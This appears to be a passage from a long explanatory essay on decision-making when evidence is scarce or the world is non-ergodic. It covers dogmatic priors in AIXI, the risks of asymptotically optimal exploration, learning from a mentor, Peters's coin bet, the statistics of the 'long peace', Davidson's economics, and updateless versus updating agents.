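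*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2019) gives a very similar pair of worlds and describes two common ways of avoiding the problem. One is to assume that the environment has no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes, and either return the agent to the start after each one or judge it only on what was still possible when the episode began. By that standard, an agent that falls into a trap in the first episode can do perfectly well in the rest. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to learn a wide enough class of environments in this way eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. That's fine for a program learning a video game, but not for one controlling a spaceship or performing surgery.

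### The dogmatic prior

In Heaven or Hell the agent gets only one choice, but a prior can also keep determining the actions of an agent that has unlimited time and many chances to experiment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000.

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each one a prior probability, typically higher for shorter programs, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real machine could run it. The length of a program depends on the programming language (strictly, on the choice of universal Turing machine), so there are many "universal" priors. Each gives some probability to every computable environment, so one might expect evidence to wash out the differences between them.

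Leike and Hutter show how to build a universal prior that prevents an agent from learning. The construction works for any computable policy π, however foolish, and uses a small number ε. It adds one hypothesis, which they call hell, to an ordinary universal prior. As long as the agent follows π, hell gives the same predictions as the ordinary prior. After the first deviation, it predicts a reward of 0 forever, the lowest on a scale from 0 to 1. Hell and the ordinary prior have weights in the ratio 1 to ε, so if ε is 0.1, hell starts with a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91%.

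While the agent follows π, both hypotheses assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the probability of hell stays at 91%. By the agent's estimate, deviating has a 91% chance of ending all reward forever and a 9% chance of yielding at most 1 per step, so the expected reward from deviating is at most 0.09 per step. The agent will therefore follow π as long as it expects π to average more than 0.1 reward per step, and it will never find out that hell does not exist, however many observations it makes.

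Suppose the agent earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly in a string of zeros and ones, and π gets every third digit right. Random guessing would get half right, but with a prior built around π, the agent keeps getting only a third right forever, because a third is more than 0.1. In the same way, it can stay with the worse of two slot machines forever.

Nobody would choose such a prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind it unnatural. But it's hard to say what makes them unnatural. One test is how much extra code such a language needs to run ordinary programs, but it needs only about log₂(1/ε) bits, which rounds up to four when ε is 0.1. Any such test also requires someone to choose a reference language for comparison.

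If the agent considers only ergodic Markov decision processes, and looks further and further ahead as time passes, the best Bayesian policy eventually does as well as possible. The dogmatic prior can't arise here, because it relies on a permanent hell and this class contains none.

An agent can also stop exploring without any threat of hell. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 afterwards, and there is a 50% chance that the change never happens. The agent values each step's reward at 90% of the one before. At the start, trying the uncertain button once is worth 0.5875 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should try it. If it tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the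 agent gives up permanently. If the button starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will never find out. Giving up is still not a mistake, because at any later step the agent would expect to lose more reward than it gained by trying again.

### Why prediction is different

The same universal priors work well for pure prediction. Ray Solomonoff proposed them in the 1960s for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. If a program generates the sequence, the total number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a constant.

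A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, and so every mistake corrects it. Suppose the prior odds are a million to one against the true hypothesis, which predicts each symbol with certainty, while its favoured rival gives each symbol a 50% chance. Every symbol doubles the odds in favour of the truth, and after 20 symbols they are about even. The dogmatic agent would have the same odds after a million steps as it had at the start. (The predictor's guarantee can still be of little use in a short life. If the shortest program in the chosen language is longer than the predictor's lifetime, the limit on its mistakes is too high to promise anything.)

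AIXI's predictions of what will happen if it keeps to its own policy converge on the truth, as expected from the convergence theorems. Leike and Hutter stress that this does not extend to actions it never takes. Two agents with different priors that follow the same policy could come to agree about everything they see and still disagree completely about what would happen if they departed from it.

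### Would forced exploration cure a bad prior?

If the trouble is that the agent never experiments, its designers could force it to. Kosoy argued about this with Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, in the comments on the LessWrong post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*. Kosoy did not think there was one correct prior. She proposed starting with a phase of pure learning, in which a human operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it do things it would not have chosen. She expected all universal priors to converge on the same result if this phase was long enough, although absurd priors would take extremely long.

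Dai asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough. The agent's prior might give a lot of weight to a world exactly like ours, except that many good things happen if somebody blows up the sun. Training would leave that hypothesis as probable as before, and the agent could later cause a disaster by acting on it. Dai argued that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced to, and that an agent with a bad prior could not explore enough to be safe. Forced exploration would help with priors in between, which a certain amount of exploration reliably turns into good ones, but he knew of no proposal for such a prior. Kosoy replied that even if someone found a formula for the right prior, a real AI could not work out all its consequences at once, so it would start from a rougher version and still need a learning phase.

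Both seem to be right, but about different hypotheses. One forced deviation would refute the hell in Leike and Hutter's proof, since that hypothesis predicts a reward of 0 at every step afterwards, but it would not refute a hell that begins only when the operator gives up control. A learning phase can correct the agent's beliefs about any action the operator can risk trying, which excludes the irreversible ones.

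### Exploring enough to be sure

One could instead design the agent to keep exploring indefinitely. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, called an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. In the strong version, the gap between its expected future reward and the best available shrinks to zero. In the weak version, only the average gap over time has to. Both are much weaker requirements than low regret, since an agent stuck in Hell can still meet them. Lattimore and Hutter concluded that no agent could meet the strong version, but Cohen and colleagues describe a later agent, Inq, that meets it with probability 1 if it discounts the future at a constant rate.

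Cohen and colleagues proved that even this modest aim is dangerous. Suppose the agent has pressed a red button 100 times and always been worse off. One computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in it the 101st press brings the maximum reward forever. If the agent never presses the button again, it will always fall far short of the best policy in that world. It has to do well in every computable world, so it must press again. If the 101st press also leaves it worse off, the same argument applies to the 102nd.

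It follows that the agent will try every computable course of action infinitely many times in any situation that keeps recurring. If one of them has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 100 tries is 37%, its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%, and in the limit the chance is zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent will either be destroyed or lose every opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find a way to destroy itself. An agent that meets only the weak version and survives may still have such opportunities, but not regularly.

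The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world leads to near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents would get into trouble even without this assumption, since they try everything anyway. The theorem doesn't establish how soon disaster would come, and it covers only agents that treat every computable world as possible. An agent that considered fewer worlds possible could stop pressing the red button, but it would then be relying on its prior to rule out the worlds in which it should have continued.

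The dogmatic prior has the opposite effect, because the possibility of a hell after any deviation stops the agent from experimenting. Here, the possibility of a heaven after one more try means that the agent can never stop experimenting. The agent can't rule out either possibility by observation before it acts. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for an agent like AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

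### Learning from a mentor

Some guarantees hold again if the agent can ask for help. In Heaven or Hell, an adviser who knows the right button only has to press it once while the agent watches, which gives the agent decisive evidence without the risk.

Kosoy worked this out for an agent that can delegate any step to an adviser, who then acts in its place. She assumes that

- the environment is one of N known Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states and actions,
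- the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and
- in every state, the adviser has at least some minimum probability of taking the best long-term action.

The agent samples one of the remaining hypotheses from its posterior and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action. If one does, the agent delegates to the adviser. It discards hypotheses once their probability falls below a threshold.

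If the agent looks ahead over an effective horizon of H steps, its total regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of delegations to H^(1/4). Leaving out the constants, the bounds are about 1,000 for regret and ten for delegations at a horizon of 10,000 steps, and a million and 100 at a horizon of 100 million. So as its horizon grows, the agent loses a smaller share of the possible reward and asks for help on a smaller share of its steps. But both bounds also grow roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses multiply them by about 1,000. The horizon would then have to exceed about 10^16 steps before the bound on regret fell below 10% of the possible reward. The algorithm may do much better in practice, since the bounds cover the worst case.

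Cohen and colleagues dropped the restriction to a short list of finite worlds. Their agent, Mentee, considers all computable environments and a range of possible mentors, and assumes that the real mentor is among them. Its prior must have finite entropy, which means there is only a finite amount for it to learn, and it must not look further and further ahead as time passes. At each step it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. Because the total it can learn is finite, the probability of deferring shrinks to zero. Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and may do better, though there is no bound on how long either will take. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. Learning from a mentor partly cures the dogmatic prior, because if the mentor breaks the rule and comes to no harm, the agent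 learns that doing so doesn't lead to hell without having to risk it.

They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee scored better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe, because Mentee can still walk into a trap while acting on its own beliefs if it has generalised badly from what it has seen.

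Plaut and colleagues wanted a guarantee with a definite rate for worlds with infinitely many states. An agent in such a world may never see the same state twice, so it has to judge how similar a new state is to earlier ones. They assume that what the mentor did in one state is almost as safe in a nearby one, and that the difference in safety grows at most in proportion to the distance between the states. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location probably carry similar risks of cancer. Without an assumption of this kind, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a mentor. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn from examples, and that the agent can observe the whole state and measure distances between states perfectly.

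The agent acts on its own when its situation is close to one where the mentor took the action it is considering. Otherwise it asks the mentor for help. It also asks at random now and then, to keep learning the mentor's policy. If n numbers describe each state, both regret and requests for help over T steps grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor in the regret. That is slower than T, so both eventually become negligible per step, though this can take a very long time. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

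| Numbers describing a state | Growth of the bound | Steps until the bound falls to 10% of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10 thousand |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 1 million |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10^22 |

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it depends on recognizing unfamiliar situations perfectly, and nobody can yet do that reliably. But they believe theirs is the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in such a setting without resets.

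The guarantees also differ when the mentor is wrong. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, but her theorem doesn't apply if the adviser might enter a trap. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make any mistake, but measure regret against the mentor. If the mentor in Heaven or Hell knows no more than the agent and presses the wrong button, an agent that copies the mentor ends up in Hell with zero regret. Asking a mentor replaces the agent's prior with the mentor's knowledge. This helps a lot if the mentor has relevant experience, but if nobody has faced the choice before, the mentor is also relying on a prior.

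### Peters's bet

The physicist Ole Peters has popularised another sense of "non-ergodic", in which the average over many players differs from one player's average over time. In his standard example, a player bets all their money on a fair coin in every round. Heads adds 50% to their wealth and tails takes away 40%. The average outcome of a round is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long run, a single player's wealth therefore shrinks by about 5% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.95.

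If everyone starts with $100, expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents and about 86% of players have lost money. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average. Peters argued in 2019 that economists had wrongly relied on the average across players, and that people should instead maximise the growth rate of their own wealth.

Economists, including Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang in 2020, replied that their theory never assumed the two averages were equal. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, does not require people to maximise expected money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value money by its logarithm, so each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Someone with that utility function would refuse Peters's bet even for a single round, because the average of ln 1.5 and ln 0.6 is about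 −0.05. For bets that multiply wealth, Peters's rule leads to the same choices as logarithmic utility. The usual theory also allows people to be more or less cautious than that, as they evidently are. Paul Samuelson had made a related point in the 1970s, that a policy almost sure to come out ahead in the long run is not the best one for everybody over any fixed number of rounds.

The economists seem to have the stronger argument about theory. Peters's arithmetic is correct, and it's a good warning against judging a repeated gamble by its average outcome. But a growth rate over time doesn't help much with a choice that someone makes only once.

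Peters's problem also has little to do with learning. His player knows the odds exactly, so there is no prior for evidence to correct. The player can also recover from a bad run, stop playing, or bet less. If they staked a quarter of their wealth each round, for instance, it would grow by about 0.6% a round in the long run. An agent in Heaven or Hell would choose correctly if it knew as much about its two buttons as Peters's player knows about the coin.

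## What if the world changes faster than it can be learned?

Peters's player tosses the same coin in every round, so each toss is evidence about the next. Suppose the casino swapped the coin now and then without telling anyone. Tosses from before the last swap would be evidence about a coin no longer in use, and the player would not know which tosses those were. Flood estimates based on a river's past have the same problem if towns have since paved over half the valley. The amount of relevant evidence may not grow even as the record gets longer each year.

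### Exponential forgetting

A simple model of this gives an observation that is k periods old a weight of λ^k, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The weights of an endless record add up to

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.95, an observation loses half its weight in about 14 periods, and the whole record never counts for more than 20 observations. It counts for 19 after sixty periods, so an agent with a thousand periods of data is hardly better informed than one with sixty.

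Twenty observations usually include several occurrences of a common event but none of a rare one. Suppose two agents estimate the chance per period of an event that never happens. One starts from Beta(1,99), with a mean of 1%, and the other from Beta(1,9), with a mean of 10%. Both restore their priors to full strength in every period and let only the observations fade. The table compares their estimates with those they would reach in a stable world, where nothing fades.

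| Periods without the event | Stable, Beta(1,99) | Stable, Beta(1,9) | λ = 0.95, Beta(1,99) | λ = 0.95, Beta(1,9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.83% | 3.3% | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.91% | 0.83% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.091% | 0.099% | 0.83% | 3.3% |

In the stable world, a long enough record without the event brings the two agents' risk estimates together. With forgetting, the estimates settle at 1/120 and 1/30, a factor of four apart. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk exceeds 2%, the agent at 1/30 will always take it and the agent at 1/120 never will.

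Letting the prior fade is worse than restoring it, even though restoring it may look like the cause of the disagreement. If the prior fades as fast as the observations do, both agents put the risk at about 1 in 3,400 after 100 quiet periods, and their estimate keeps shrinking exponentially. Evidence worth 20 observations cannot support an estimate that low. By the rule of three, 20 trials without an event only put the risk below about 15%.

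A quiet record also provides little evidence about λ. For the agent with the prior Beta(1,99), 100 quiet periods would favour perfect memory over λ = 0.95 by a factor of only 1.2.

### Learning how the world changes

A more capable agent would learn from experience how the world changes instead of fixing λ in advance. Influenza shows that this can work. The virus changes every year, so last winter's infections are weak evidence about next winter's strain. But health agencies have watched it change through dozens of winters and have a fair idea of how bad a season usually is and how much seasons vary.

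Suppose that history divides into regimes, stretches of time in which the chance of the event stays the same, and that each regime draws its own chance from some wider distribution. Observations within a regime reveal that regime's chance. To predict the next regime the agent needs the wider distribution, which it can learn only by comparing regimes. If the chances vary between regimes with a standard deviation of τ, and single observations vary with a standard deviation of σ, then after m regimes of n observations each the average has a standard error of

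√(τ²/m + σ²/(mn))

More observations per regime shrink only the second term. With five regimes, the error stays above 44% of τ even with a million observations in each.

The sample size for this lesson is therefore the number of past regimes, so the two agents face their original problem again, with regimes as the observations. If none of five past regimes contained a catastrophe, and the agents start from the same priors as before, their estimates of the share of regimes with a catastrophe are 0.95% and 6.7%, a factor of seven apart. The 95% upper bound on the share is 45%.

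Regimes are also harder to count than rocket flights. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) looked for them in the record of wars since the early nineteenth century in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*. Their method cuts the record into segments, scores how consistent the data are within each one, and penalises every extra cut. They found changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994, which makes five regimes. Four changes in about 190 years are compatible with a true average anywhere from one every 19 years to one every 175.

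The penalty works much like a prior on how often the world changes, since a lower penalty produces more cuts. Fagan and colleagues first tested the standard methods on simulated data containing 600 wars, with a single change in the middle. Most methods did not find exactly one change. The most successful, which can detect at most one, placed it within eight wars of the correct position about a fifth of the time. The researchers then used a more flexible method on the historical data.

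Cheng (2022), in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*, shows that an agent that allows for any sequence of changes can do worse than one that ignores the data. A film service knows that viewers like its standard film half the time. If a new film suits a certain group, each viewer in it has at least a 60% chance of liking the film, and the chance can differ between viewers. If the film does not suit them, each has a 1/3 chance. Suppose the film does not suit them, and a third of the viewers like it. One version of the first hypothesis assigns a 100% chance of liking the film to each viewer who liked it and a 60% chance to each who did not. This version fits the data better than the truth does, by a factor of 1.026 per viewer, or about 140 billion after 1,000 viewers. A service that keeps the best-fitting hypothesis will therefore recommend the new film, even though viewers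 are more likely to enjoy the standard one.

Cheng shows that Bayesian updating can also become certain of something false in such cases. The proposed remedy is to compare only averages. No version of the first hypothesis has an average below 60%, so an observed average of one third rules it out. This works because both hypotheses still limit what future viewers can be like. A hypothesis without such limits would make no prediction that the data could contradict.

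### Has war become rarer since 1945?

The great powers have not fought a major war against each other since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace" in 1986, and RealClearWorld's *The End of the Longest Peace?* (2025) describes it as the longest such period since the Roman Empire. People disagree about whether this peace shows that war has become less likely.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence of many kinds had declined. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to Nassim Taleb written around 2012, he called the long peace a fact about the past and said he was not making a forecast. But he thought luck was an unlikely explanation, because wars between developed states had dropped suddenly to almost none, conquest of territory had nearly vanished, conscription and military spending as a share of output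 had fallen sharply, and France and Germany no longer planned to fight each other.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each. Those with at least 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average, so they considered sixty years without one far too short to show that the risk had fallen. If such conflicts arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of sixty quiet years is 52%. Those quiet years would be only 1.4 times as likely if the rate had halved, and only 1.9 times as likely if such wars had stopped entirely.

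Cirillo and Taleb therefore wrote that the data were neither for nor against a structural change. They go further in their abstract, saying the data conflict with the claim of a decline, but a ratio of 1.9 in favour of that claim does not justify this. Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war, and Pinker objected that nobody can conclude there was no change without comparing the periods just before and just after the Second World War.

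That comparison comes from *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset. He used Correlates of War, a standard database, to study 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and had at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the dates were consistent with a constant rate. Among the larger wars, those ten times as deadly were about 30% as common, so the distribution of deaths had a very thick tail.

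Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed. The simplest version keeps the 95 real starting dates and gives each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. Clauset counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter. In the real record, there were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. In 62% of the simulated histories, some stretch of at least 64 years had five large wars or fewer. A long peace like the real one would therefore be common even if the risk of war never changed.

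The 62% is the chance that such a stretch turns up anywhere in 181 years. For someone who had picked out 1940 in advance, the relevant figure is the chance of five or fewer large wars in those particular 64 years, which is about 15% at the overall rate of 24 in 181 years. The 15% applies if people had a reason to expect a change in the 1940s, such as nuclear weapons or the United Nations, and the 62% applies if they noticed the date because peace followed. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, suggests the latter, and compares the long peace to the Texan who shoots at a barn and paints the target around the holes. The historian Henry Buckle had already announced in the 1850s, after nearly forty years of peace for Britain, that war was dying out.

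On the same counts, a model with one constant rate up to 1939 and another from 1940, each chosen to fit as well as possible, has a likelihood 3.3 times that of a single constant rate. No change of rate in 1940 could get more support than that from these data. A sceptic who starts at 20 to 1 against a change is still at 6 to 1 against, and a believer who starts at 20 to 1 in favour moves to 67 to 1.

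Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last to count as evidence. He continued the simulated histories beyond 2003 and extended the real one at its post-war pace of one large war every 12.8 years. The real pattern became rarer than 95% of the simulated ones only after another 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, that point would come only a few decades sooner. He told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten the wait. The disagreement matters in practice because, if the odds are constant, the chance of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

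Clauset added that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic. This seems too strong. At the 95% confidence level, five large wars in 64 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 5.5 years to one every 39 years, which covers everything from a slight rise on the pre-1940 rate to a sixfold fall. Clauset says the test has little power with so few large wars, which weakens the case for stability as much as the case for change.

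Other studies of whether war has changed use different methods and reach different answers. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that place a change in 1950 or 1965 for wars between states, and around 1950 for wider sets of wars. Spagat and Stijn van Weezel rejected the hypothesis of no change, but only for some definitions of a large war. The results depend heavily on whether researchers divide deaths by world population, as Pinker does. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, and that doing so implies population growth in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Defenders reply that dividing by population measures the risk to an average person.

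More recent work has not settled the matter. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) studied conflicts from 1814 to 2014 and found that the gaps between them follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.3. On that pattern a gap ten times as long is about half as common, so long quiet spells between two countries are not unusual. *Pi-Change* (2026) presents a method that lets analysts supply likely dates of change as a prior, and applies it to combat deaths using 1914 and 1939. This makes the prior explicit, but those dates come from the wars in the record, so the same events are counted twice. Clauset's data stop in 2003, so they leave out the war in Ukraine, which has killed far more soldiers than his threshold for a large war.

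Counting wars therefore changes most people's views only a little, so Pinker's argument depends more on his other evidence. Clauset accepts that alliances, trade and democracy appear to reduce the risk of war, but he points out that alliances can unravel, democracies can fail, and wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia while Europe was at peace. Pinker allows that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become worse.

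### Davidson's non-ergodic economy

Clauset treats constant odds as the default unless a critic provides evidence against them. Paul Davidson, the economist who called economies shaped by crucial decisions non-ergodic, rejected that default for much of economic life. In *Is Probability Theory Relevant for Uncertainty?* (1991), he argued that under "true" uncertainty people do not act on probability distributions, whether estimated from past data or drawn from personal belief.

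In *Uncertainty is central to Keynesian economics*, the economist Steven Hail explains that Davidson called an economy ergodic if it has underlying probability distributions, even if no one can discover them. A non-ergodic economy has none, because people's decisions create the future. Statistics on past investment booms would then not help a firm decide whether to build a factory. Davidson followed John Maynard Keynes in thinking that such uncertainty explains why people hold money.

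In the forgetting model, this gives every past observation a weight of zero. A Bayesian would fall back on the prior, but Davidson rejected that too. In the notes to his 2015 rejoinder, he complained that Bayesians would have ignorant people treat the possible outcomes as equally probable. But de Finetti's approach requires only consistent prices, so it does not determine the firm's prior.

O'Donnell (2014), in *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty*, called Davidson's approach untenable and attributed uncertainty to the limits of human abilities, not the nature of the economy. Davidson (2015), in *A rejoinder to O'Donnell's critique*, answered that he had never claimed all economic activity was non-ergodic, only that Keynes had dropped the assumption that it was all ergodic. O'Donnell replied twice in 2016, and *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique*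 (2016) uses a simple model of ergodicity that lacks many of the properties Davidson's approach assigns to ergodicity.

The critics are right about the mathematics, because ergodicity and unchanging odds are different properties. Suppose somebody picks at random between a coin with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 10% chance, then tosses it forever. The process is not ergodic, since the long-run frequency of heads is 90% or 10%, depending on the coin, while the average across the two coins is 50%. Yet the coin's past tosses are an excellent guide to its future ones. Suppose instead that the chance of war switches at random between a high and a low value, about twice a century, forever. That process is ergodic, and frequencies over a million years would be reliable, but the last fifty years could be a poor guide to the next fifty.

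So Davidson's problem can arise in an ergodic world and be absent from a non-ergodic one, depending on how many observations of the present regime, or how many past regimes, a person can study before having to choose. His defenders could reply that new technologies and institutions create possibilities that no earlier regime contained, and that a distribution fitted to past regimes would miss them. That is plausible, but a finite record cannot prove it, just as 95 wars cannot prove that the odds of war are constant. The firm has the same statistics whether the probabilities do not exist or nobody can find them.

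## Is an updating agent as bound to its prior as a committed one?

Davidson's firm, the director of an unprecedented experiment and the agent facing two unmarked buttons all have to act on a prior, because the evidence that could correct it comes too late or never. An updating agent in their position may be as bound by its prior as a committed one. Whether it is depends on how strong the evidence is, and on whether an agent's action after one observation can change its payoff after another.

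### When payoffs do not interact

If the payoff after each observation depends only on what the agent does after that observation, an updating agent and a committed one always make the same choice, whether the evidence is strong or weak.

Suppose two officials are each deciding whether to halt a project that might cause a catastrophe. Halting loses 1 unit of value and the catastrophe would lose 10, so both would halt if they thought the catastrophe was at least 10% likely. One official puts the probability at 1% and the other at 20%. Then they receive a warning that is twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first official moves from 1% to 2% and still lets the project continue, while the second moves from 20% to 33% and still halts it.

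Committed officials would have chosen a policy before hearing anything. Suppose the alarm sounds with probability 2/3 if the catastrophe is coming and 1/3 if it isn't. The table gives the expected cost of each policy under each official's prior.

| Policy | Prior of 1% | Prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Halt only if the alarm sounds | 0.37 | 1.07 |
| Halt only if the alarm stays silent | 0.73 | 1.93 |
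| Always halt | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first official never halts and the second always does, as they would if they had updated. Silence lowers the second official's probability to 11%, which is still just high enough to halt. So in this case, an updating agent is as bound to its prior as a committed one.

But the officials are bound to their priors because the alarm is weak. The first would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach 10%, and the second would need a ratio of 2.25 in the other direction to fall below it. Four independent warnings of the same strength would have a combined likelihood ratio of 16, enough to make the first official halt. A committed official with the same prior would also halt, because the best policy from the start would have included halting after four warnings.

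The updating agent and the committed one are guaranteed to choose alike only if they have a single prior. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, note that an agent with one probability distribution, revised by Bayes' rule, never has a reason to abandon its earlier plan, but an agent with a set of possible priors may. Suppose a doctor knows that a third of patients have tuberculosis and the rest have flu, but knows nothing about how either disease relates to where patients live. Before learning a patient's address, the policy with the best worst case is to diagnose flu every time, which is wrong for a third of patients. After the doctor learns the address, whatever it is, the probability of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1, so the choice with the best worst case is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. People often refuse to settle on one prior when a risk is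 unprecedented, and for them sticking to the plan can be better than reconsidering it, even though no payoffs interact.

Grünwald and Halpern also consider an agent that adopts a uniform prior because it is convenient. Suppose 45% of patients have tuberculosis, and a doctor has seen one patient from a certain neighbourhood, who had it. With a uniform prior on how addresses relate to the disease, the probability for the next patient from there rises to 52%, and the diagnosis switches from flu to tuberculosis. If addresses have no bearing on the disease, the doctor is now wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%. By a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, an agent that believes its prior expects free evidence never to hurt, but an agent that adopted its prior for convenience has no such assurance while it has little evidence.

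### When payoffs interact

Interaction usually arises because somebody predicts what the agent would do in a situation and acts on that prediction elsewhere. Suppose the committed and updating agents agree on what each option would lead to in every possible world, including its effects through such predictions. They then differ only in the weights they give the worlds. The committed agent uses its prior, P, and the updating agent uses its posterior, Q.

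Put all payoffs on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and let ε be the total variation distance between P and Q. Switching from one set of weights to the other then changes the expected payoff of any option by at most ε. Let a be the best option by the prior and b the best by the posterior. Then

value of a by Q ≥ value of a by P − ε ≥ value of b by P − ε ≥ value of b by Q − 2ε

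The middle step holds because a is the best option under P. The committed agent's choice is therefore within 2ε of the best option by the updating agent's own beliefs. When the evidence barely moves the prior, the two agents choose either the same option or options that the updating agent considers almost equally good.

The distance ε depends on the strength of the evidence. If the evidence favours no hypothesis over another by more than a factor of r, then ε is at most

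(√r − 1) / (√r + 1)

A thousand years without the event provide a likelihood ratio of roughly r = 1.1 against a one in 10,000 annual risk. Evidence of that strength can shift a probability by at most 2.4 percentage points, so the updating and committed agents' choices differ in value by at most 4.8% of the whole scale. The largest possible shift in probability is 17 points for r = 2 and 82 points for r = 100.

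This guarantee is weaker than it looks when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe, because the scale then extends down to the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the cost of the precaution, 4.8% of the scale is 48 times that cost, so two agents can be that close and still disagree about whether to take the precaution.

In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a fair coin, asks for $100 after tails, and pays $10,000 after heads to anyone who would have paid after tails. Suppose the agent can't see the coin, a witness who is right 55% of the time reports tails, and Omega asks for a binding decision now on whether the agent will pay if the coin turns out to be tails. A committed agent uses its prior and values agreeing to pay at $4,950. An updating agent values it at 0.45 × $10,000 − 0.55 × $100 = $4,445, so both agree to pay. The updating agent chooses differently from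 the committed one only if its probability of heads falls below 1 in 101, which takes a likelihood ratio of more than 100 in favour of tails.

In the original puzzle, the agent learns for certain that the coin landed tails. Its probability of tails rises from 50% to 100%, so ε is 0.5 and 2ε covers the entire scale. The guarantee therefore no longer rules anything out, and the two agents do opposite things.

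### One chance, but decisive evidence

In counterfactual mugging, Omega comes only once, yet the committed agent pays and the updating agent doesn't. The updating agent has seen how the coin landed, and that observation overrides any prior short of certainty. So the two agents agree in Heaven or Hell because neither has any evidence, not because they have only one chance to choose.

The claim that an updating agent is just as bound to its prior gives defenders of commitment only limited help. They can fairly say that the updating agent also depends on its prior when the evidence is weak, but then the two agents mostly choose the same acts, so it hardly matters which kind one is. When it matters a great deal, that is usually because the evidence is strong, and in those cases the updating agent isn't bound to its prior.

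*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) gives a more realistic case. Alice is playing Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The other driver predicts her policy perfectly and chooses the best response to it. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the other driver swerves. If her policy is to keep going whatever she sees, the other driver swerves.

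There is also some probability p that the other driver is reckless and keeps going no matter what. If she never swerves, she then loses 10p on average. If she swerves once she sees the other driver keep going, she loses 1 for certain, because a driver who predicts this will keep going too. She should therefore refuse to swerve if p is below 10% under her prior.

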